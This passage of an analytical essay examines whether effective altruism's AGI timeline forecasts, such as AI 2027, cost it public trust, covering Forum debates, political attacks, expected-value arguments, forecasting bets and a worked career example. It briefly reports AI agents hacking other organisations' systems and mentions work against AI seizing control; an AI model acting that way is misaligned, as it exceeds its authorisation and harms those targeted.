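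The writer found that old panics about trains and electricity, which people sometimes compare with fears of AI, were mostly about local harm, such as the belief that the motion of trains drove passengers mad. Some people did fear in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider would end the world, but physicists agreed that the collider was safe. There is no such agreement about AI. The writer also thought the Y2K computer bug was a poor comparison, because programmers had spent years preventing the failures that people later mocked them for expecting.

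The search had limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers shared the writer's concerns. It also took place before *AI 2027* gave the public a specific year to remember.

A false accusation of error can still reduce trust if people believe it. Experiments on advisers suggest that a plainly visible error reduces trust most when the adviser was confident, and many readers of a headline about *AI 2027* being "postponed" will have thought they were seeing such an error.

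### Doubts inside the movement

In December 2025, when talk of an AI bubble was at its height, Yarrow Bouchard argued on the Forum that effective altruists greatly overestimated how close AGI was. Bouchard blamed low standards of evidence, called *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* unserious scholarship, and thought the movement had picked up bad habits from LessWrong. Bouchard wanted members to discard the weak work and rebuild the argument from the beginning, even if they reached the same conclusion.

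One commenter agreed that members overestimated the imminence of AGI and would lose some credibility, but thought Bouchard's evidence didn't justify so much confidence. In the survey, 76% of experts called it unlikely that current approaches would lead to AGI, but most of them could still have given it more than a 10% chance. The commenter thought that chance justified the few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year that the movement devoted to AI. Another reader pointed out that the survey was consistent with this interpretation but didn't support it, since nobody had asked the experts for a number.

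Others disputed that a 10% chance settles the matter. They argued that money spent on AI could have gone to nuclear disarmament, and that some AI safety strategies might do harm, such as encouraging an arms race with China. Someone replied that an expected value calculation already includes the lost benefit and the possible harm, which is true only if the person doing the calculation estimates both honestly.

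Another commenter separated two complaints that Bouchard had combined. One is that the movement spends too much on AI because AGI is remote. The other is that members have reasoned less carefully about AI since ChatGPT appeared. Someone can accept the second and still think the spending is about right. The second complaint matters more for trust, because the same carelessness could affect the movement's other work.

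One member who had been around the movement's founders in Oxford recalled that people there took AI seriously by 2014, long before many of them expected AGI soon. As late as 2022, MacAskill wrote that AGI might be more than 50 years away. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, members who joined because they thought a small chance of catastrophe was worth reducing will have little reason to leave, far less than those who changed careers because they expected AGI within five years.

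Some members object to the movement's shift toward AI even if the forecasts prove accurate. If AGI arrives in 2028, 80,000 Hours will look far-sighted, but someone who came to it for advice about a career in animal welfare still won't have received that advice.

All this comes from a few dozen people who chose to comment. Their comments show that some members expect a loss of credibility, but can't show how common that expectation is or whether anyone has left the movement.

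### What 2026 changed

AI progress in 2026 was faster than most forecasts, and the public became more worried. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The public is still listening to warnings about AI, though some people feared it would stop.

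But worrying about AI doesn't imply trusting effective altruists. If only 2% of adults know the movement, as in early 2025, at most about one in 30 of the people worried in that poll could have an opinion of it. More people have probably heard of it since, because the Trump administration began attacking it by name in September 2026.

That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, and several industry leaders called for slower development. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one of his under secretaries called its ideology "dangerous". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to present effective altruists as the enemy.

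In 2025 Sacks said that the warnings had turned out to be wrong. By 2026 he was mainly questioning people's motives, which no forecasting record could settle. That year, according to Scribner, he described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to the movement that were pushing for regulation. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

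Officials' criticism of the movement became harsher during a year of unexpectedly fast AI progress, which suggests that they did not distrust it mainly because its forecasts seemed too early. In Nolan and Forlini's simpler explanation, the administration fears that regulation would help China and hurt the stock market, and it attacks effective altruism to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Trump also still rejects the warnings themselves. He told Nvidia's chief executive that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

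Nolan and Forlini also note that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. They suggest that the attacks may be giving the movement publicity, but the warnings from industry leaders that provoked the campaign could just as easily explain the change.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the founders of effective altruism, thinks events have vindicated the movement. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), he writes that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and he cites recent cases in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations' systems. These incidents support the movement's claims about what kind of danger to expect, but they are much weaker evidence for its predicted dates for AGI, since an AI can act against people's wishes without being generally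 intelligent.

Singer also says, citing The Economist, that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. That agrees with Pulse, but he gives no figure or date for the survey, so we can't tell from it whether support has changed since 2025.

Few people have publicly changed their opinion of the movement because of its forecasts. The closest positive example is Rao (2026), a blogger who has known many of its members for almost 20 years. In *EA Safety*, he writes that he used to ignore the movement but now takes it seriously because it has become "too big and consequential to safely ignore". He is describing its power, though, and his subtitle says that its promise to solve AI safety leaves the world with two problems. The philosopher Émile Torres was still defending the movement in 2019 and turned against it within months, but this was years before the forecasts discussed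 here.

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) objects to the movement's predictions, but not to their dates. Greenwood imagines a world that entrusts drone safety to bloggers who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people, while experienced aviation engineers get no money. Someone who finds the predicted scenario absurd and the forecasters unqualified will care very little whether they said 2027 or 2035.

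### Money, ideology and the shadow of FTX

Critics have suggested at least five reasons for distrusting the movement, and the evidence that each has actually reduced trust varies a great deal.

| Suggested cause | Evidence that it reduced trust |
|---|---|
| FTX | Two survey waves link it to worse opinions |
| AGI dates that seemed to fail | Statements by a few officials and commentators, mostly existing critics |
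| Too much attention to AI | Comments from some members |
| Ties to AI companies | Articles by critics |
| Ideology | Articles and official statements, plus a gap between the parties that existed before the 2026 attacks |

FTX still appears in new criticism of effective altruism four years after its collapse. Strom's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (2026) uses it to attack both the movement and Anthropic, in which FTX had invested. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticises Manifund, a fundraising organisation in the movement, for hiring Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister company and was convicted of fraud. The hiring caused an uproar, and it shows how the movement can damage trust again without making any forecast.

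Anthropic's planned IPO has drawn even more attention to money. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, warns that the IPO will bring billions of dollars to a movement that produced Bankman-Fried and whose umbrella organisation bought an Oxfordshire mansion for about $18.5 million. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's rich embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. Neither writer bases their criticism on a failed prediction.

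People who want to stop advanced AI also complain about these ties. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and many of Anthropic's early employees and funders had connections with the movement. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has tried to distance himself from the movement, but its opponents still target him. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report an effort to make him the face of AI "doomerism".

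The charge of ideology comes mostly from the right. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press, Sankar (2026) objects that effective altruists refuse to put Americans, or even humans, first, and compares them to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. According to Singer, a White House memo made a similar point more crudely, accusing the movement of "putting shrimp over families".

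Among survey respondents who were new to effective altruism in early 2025, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans liked its description. Republicans were less receptive well before the administration's campaign, which may have widened the gap since. The movement is also an easy target because about 70% of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite.

Some of these criticisms contradict each other. Sankar accuses effective altruists of trying to keep AI from ordinary Americans, while Williams says they are too close to the industry to stop it. The movement could not satisfy both critics even if every forecast came true.

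The forecasts do make the suspicion about money worse, though. Marcus called documents like *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies that want investors to believe AGI is near. The AI Futures Project now wants a pause in frontier development, an unlikely goal if it were marketing for those companies. But a forecast can help a company whatever its author intended, and some effective altruists own shares in Anthropic. A critic who thinks they profit from predicting AGI may see even an accurate forecast as marketing.

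## How should a movement state and act on uncertain forecasts?

A 10% chance of AGI this decade is enough to justify preparing for it if the preparation does real good, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does. Effective altruists can therefore publish modest probabilities and still ask for urgent action. A programmer would need a much higher probability to justify quitting without another job.

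### The argument from a 10% chance

The Forum user Mjreard made the case for relying on a 10% chance in reply to Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025). The argument has four premises:

- The chance really is 10% or more.
- The outcome matters enormously.
- Extra work makes a good outcome more likely.
- Too few other people are doing that work.

Suppose the movement spends $1.5 billion on AI over five years, and that the same money could save one life per $5,000 elsewhere, or 300,000 lives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving and could kill all 8 billion people, the AI spending saves as many lives on average if it lowers the chance that AGI kills everyone by

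300,000 / (0.1 × 8 billion) ≈ 0.04 percentage points.

If the chance of AGI is 1%, the spending would have to lower it by about 0.4 points. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. But nobody can measure a change of 0.04 points, and badly chosen work could raise the risk by that much.

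Bouchard disputed the first premise by comparing it to the astrophysicist Avi Loeb's estimate of a 30–40% chance that alien probes have entered the solar system and threaten humanity. Even a 1% chance of that would justify spending something on defence, but high stakes don't make a probability credible. The 10% figure for AGI has much broader support than Loeb's, though the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI only a 1% chance by 2030. Another reader doubted the fourth premise because governments and universities now put so much money and talent into AI. Ord thinks the share that goes into reducing the risk of extinction is still far too small.

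Mjreard said that an expected value calculation already counts what the money could have achieved elsewhere. Arepo, another Forum user, replied that the result then depends on how likely and how bad other catastrophes are. Suppose such catastrophes have a 1–2% chance of happening each year, and that a collapse of civilisation is half as bad as extinction because the survivors might never recover. Over ten years, that is as bad as a 5–9% chance of extinction. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of causing extinction if it does, AI adds a 5% chance of extinction. On these numbers, neither risk is clearly worse, and donors should fund whatever reduces risk most cheaply.

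Arepo also thought that some proposals made in the name of safety increase the danger, citing Aschenbrenner's call to race China, a plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang for states to sabotage rivals' AI projects, and Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on data centres. Mjreard said that these writers were mostly predicting what states would do, and that little of the movement's money went to them. Arepo pointed out that Yudkowsky had written about what "we" need to do.

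A third user, David T, added that even a lawful, well-argued pause could do harm if the AI it stopped would have helped medical researchers and never become dangerous. Donors have funded both a charity that became a commercial AI developer (apparently OpenAI) and lobbyists who want to pause AI. David T thought both donations might have been mistakes and doubted that both could have been right.

The 10% argument supports working on AI in general, but it can't justify a particular project. A project that would do harm if AGI is far away requires a higher probability of imminent AGI than one that would only waste effort.

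### If AGI comes later

Work on AI may keep much of its value if AGI arrives after 2030. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, compares what the same effort would achieve if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It tentatively concludes that efforts to stop AI from seizing control achieve most if that automation is 2–10 years away. Within that range, researchers who can start immediately have the most effect if automation comes early, and donors if it comes late, because new projects need time before they can use large sums. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, probably achieve most if automation is more than ten years away.

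The movement has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates it would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027, though by then governments might have dealt with much of the problem themselves.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord uses his own work as an example. A book takes about five years to have much effect. Ord thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should halve the value, but the book could still be the better choice if it would achieve several times as much as any quicker project.

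One reader, who put the chance of full automation of AI research within five years at 50%, still thought most people should concentrate on early dates. The reader argued that work aimed at early AGI usually stays useful if AGI comes late, while slow projects achieve little if it comes early. Ord would rather have different people prepare for different dates. He read Kokotajlo's forecast at the time as giving transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Under that forecast, a movement that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong term.

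### Four ways to talk about dates

Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. The table puts that forecast in four ways.

| Way of speaking | Ord's forecast in that form |
|---|---|
| Probabilities with a range | About 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2038, but it could take a century |
| A possibility | We can't rule it out in the next few years |
| A dated scenario | A story in which AI transforms the world in 2031 |
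| No date | Nobody should build superintelligence before we know it is safe |

Probabilities with a range are the most informative way to state a forecast. Ord warns that when forecasters name a single year, most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Experiments suggest that listeners don't mind numerical uncertainty, but many struggle to use it. One Forum reader said that most friends would need an hour's explanation to follow a probability distribution. Another suggested giving the dates by which the event has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening, much as American universities publish the middle range of their students' test scores.

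"We can't rule it out soon" is easy to understand, but its weakness is that it is almost impossible to refute. Someone could say the same about Loeb's alien probes, and a minister could pick whichever date is most convenient. For ordinary conversation, Ord suggests adding a probable date, by saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

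*A dated scenario* reaches far more people and shows how one event might lead to another. Its defenders say people need warning of a serious danger that could come early, even if it probably won't. But Ord expects some people to write off the whole community when 2027 passes. A LessWrong user who shared that concern offered to help write equally vivid scenarios set later. Three scenarios with early, middle and late dates would be much harder to mistake for a single prediction.

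Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group campaigning for a halt to frontier AI development, recommends *leaving dates out*. She thinks the danger has been too high and too close for years, and that a good plan shouldn't change with every new forecast. She has seen people drop promising projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones. In her experience, dates also frighten newcomers and lead to quibbling. A critic replied that most of the people who will make the important decisions don't yet believe powerful AI is coming, and that forecasts have helped to persuade some of them.

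Elmore's advice suits a campaign that would ask for the same thing whatever the date, but it doesn't help a student choosing a degree. Even the case for a pause depends partly on timing, because pausing decades too early would give up useful technology for little extra safety. If forecasters never give dates, nobody can check their accuracy either.

### Does modesty waste the chance to act?

Mjreard wanted members to stress their uncertainty again, as they did before ChatGPT, but wondered whether so much modesty would lose them their influence in the 10% of cases where it matters most. Suppose a confident message doubles the movement's influence if AGI arrives by 2030 and halves its later influence if AGI doesn't. With a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, exaggerating does more good than harm on average if influence is worth more than 4.5 times as much when AGI is near, which someone who fears early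 AGI could easily believe.

The calculation leaves out what happens when listeners discover that the movement inflates its numbers and start to discount all of them. It also assumes that people act only on near-certainty. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as usual, and can say "20%" while preparing to evacuate the town. Effective altruists can likewise admit that they are unsure when AGI will arrive while being firm about what to do.

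### Scores and bets

The easiest way to hold forecasters to account is to have them publish probabilities that others can score. Such scoring has already exposed large errors by both enthusiasts and sceptics. With a bet, forecasters also lose money if they are wrong.

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* challenged the LessWrong post that had called on the movement's leaders to sound an alarm. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. The milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 90% on a test of competition maths, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both more than two years before the deadline. Barnett later called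 the bet a bad one even for someone who expected AGI fairly late, because anyone who knew the tests could have seen how fast scores were rising.

The pair also offered a 2030 version at three to one in their own favour. An opponent could expect to profit only if they were more than 75% sure that AI would reach at least two milestones, yet the post the pair were answering had given only a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so people who expected AGI soon should have found them likely. He also said good milestones were very hard to devise.

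In a bet on extinction, the pessimist also can't collect if he is right. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, avoided this problem by paying first, giving €10,000 to PauseAI, which Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028. For Colbourn, this is like borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation.

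Commenters told Colbourn that an ordinary loan would be cheaper. He answered that he had no stable income to borrow against, and that he mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the danger. One critic disliked publicity bets presented as statements of belief. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, because he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay. If he does have to repay, Grilo will have won without proving much. Survival was nearly certain on Grilo's view and 50% likely on Colbourn's, so it is evidence for Grilo's view by a ratio of only two to one.

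A bet on the economy avoids that problem. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo (2025) staked $2,000 against Manheim's $1,000 that average US unemployment in 2027 won't exceed 8%. Manheim should expect to gain if he thinks the chance of unemployment above 8% is more than one in three. But he called the odds close to fair, and he was worried about a recession as well as AI, so a win for him may be weak evidence about AI. Another user argued that bets are more informative when both sides expect a good profit.

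Grilo has a standing offer to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. When he proposed a larger bet on unemployment in 2029, the Forum user Thomas Kwa declined, saying he had no strong view on the question. Others may refuse because they lack the cash or doubt that the other side will pay, so an unaccepted offer is only weak evidence that believers are insincere.

### Setting a review date

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposes that LessWrong's users pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the world in January 2028 still feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine calls this a collective "stop loss order", after an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. The post compares the users' talk of danger to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting higher, and suggests that some of this talk expresses private distress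 more than evidence about AI.

Several users objected to the date. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 most likely, so a quiet 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of recorded predictions. Others preferred 2032 or 2034, when they expected growth in computing power to have slowed. Another user agreed that burnout was a real problem but thought Valentine had the order backwards, and that people should relax now and work hardest as AGI gets close. Someone else pointed out that a quiet 2028 would provide evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any about how dangerous it will be.

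The condition Valentine set now looks unlikely to be met. AI's time horizon grew more than tenfold between mid-2025 and November 2026, so January 2028 will probably feel very different from mid-2025 even if AGI is still far away. Valentine's question about distress would still be unanswered, because most commenters discussed what would change their forecast dates and not what would show that fear had distorted their judgment.

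Bouchard tied the test of these forecasts to an event instead of a date, asking readers to keep the post until the AI bubble bursts and then rethink their belief in imminent AGI. When it does, Bouchard expects some forecasters to evade the test by reinterpreting a failed prediction until it looks right, and others by postponing the date a year, every year. But a crash would also be an imperfect test, since investors can lose fortunes on a technology that keeps improving.

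Forecasters could promise to re-examine their reasoning on the date by which they were 90% sure the predicted event would have happened. In Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for an Automated Coder, that date is April 2030. In Lifland's, it is October 2070, so he would have to name earlier milestones for a review to be useful.

### A programmer's decision

A software engineer earns $150,000 a year, close to the US average for the occupation. Suppose the job either lasts at least ten more years or ends after three. Another career pays $110,000 after a year of unpaid training, and a $3,000 evening course can replace that year. If software jobs end, displaced engineers may rush into the new career and earn half as much there as people who joined earlier. The table shows average earnings over ten years, in thousands of dollars, for three probabilities that the job will end.

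| Choice | 10% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay without preparing, no rush | 1,461 | 1,344 | 1,188 |
| Stay and take the course, no rush | 1,469 | 1,385 | 1,273 |
| Stay without preparing, rush | 1,428 | 1,212 | 924 |
| Stay and take the course, rush | 1,431 | 1,231 | 965 |
| Leave now | 990 | 990 | 990 |

The course pays off at all three levels, though only barely at 10%. Quitting now pays off only if there is a rush and the engineer's credence is above about 76%. Without a rush, quitting loses money even if the job is certain to end, because three more years of salary are worth more than an early start. If the job would end after one year instead of three, the threshold for quitting ahead of a rush falls to about 59%, which is still well over 40%.

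The engineer may also have an option between taking a course and quitting, such as moving to a role that pays 10% less but that AI won't replace. If other engineers will rush to move too, this is worth doing when the forecast has more than a 22% chance of being right. If they won't, the chance has to be above 53%. The engineer should therefore stay put at 10% and move at 80%, but at 40% the decision depends on whether there will be a rush.

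Some precautions make sense at any of the three figures, such as saving enough to live on for a year, learning to work with AI agents, and avoiding debts that only an engineer's salary can repay. Giving up retirement savings doesn't make sense even at 80%. Valentine reports hearing people in the community say there is no point in saving because they won't live that long, but that conclusion follows from a forecast of extinction rather than unemployment. Someone who expects to lose a job needs savings more than most people do.

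The choice of new career matters too, because AI that can replace software engineers may soon do other desk jobs. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has no practical experience and hasn't earned anyone's trust. He guesses that such a system could need six months to 20 years to become competent at senior jobs, depending on the job. Work that relies on long experience and personal trust may therefore last longer.

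The table covers only money. A very early forecast date for AGI can be a reason against retraining for an engineer who wants to move into AI safety, a route that 80,000 Hours has long recommended. If AGI arrives in two years, a three-year degree will finish too late, and the engineer would do better to offer the skills they already have.

### What an adviser owes

If the engineer quits on an 80% forecast and the job survives, then compared with staying and taking the course, the decision costs about $507,000 over ten years, which no careers charity could repay. If a hundred engineers follow the same advice and the forecast is wrong, the advice fails for all of them at once, so an adviser can't count on successes to make up for failures.

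Most of the adviser's duties therefore come before anyone acts. The adviser should tell the engineer the probability and the range, exactly what the forecast predicts, and who disagrees. The adviser should also disclose any shares in AI companies or vacancies to fill, and recommend the smallest step that would be enough. When the forecast changes, the adviser should tell the people who relied on it. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved about two years earlier, and a plan that fitted the first date might not fit the second.

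Ord told Wiblin that people dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, but that feeling like a "chump" isn't the same as having made the wrong decision. Someone who prepared for an AGI that didn't arrive may also feel like a chump without having made the wrong decision. An adviser can honestly tell them this only if they knew the odds, and should still explain whether those odds were reasonable and help them back into work. An adviser who promised certainty or hid doubts owes them an apology and a correction as prominent as the original advice.
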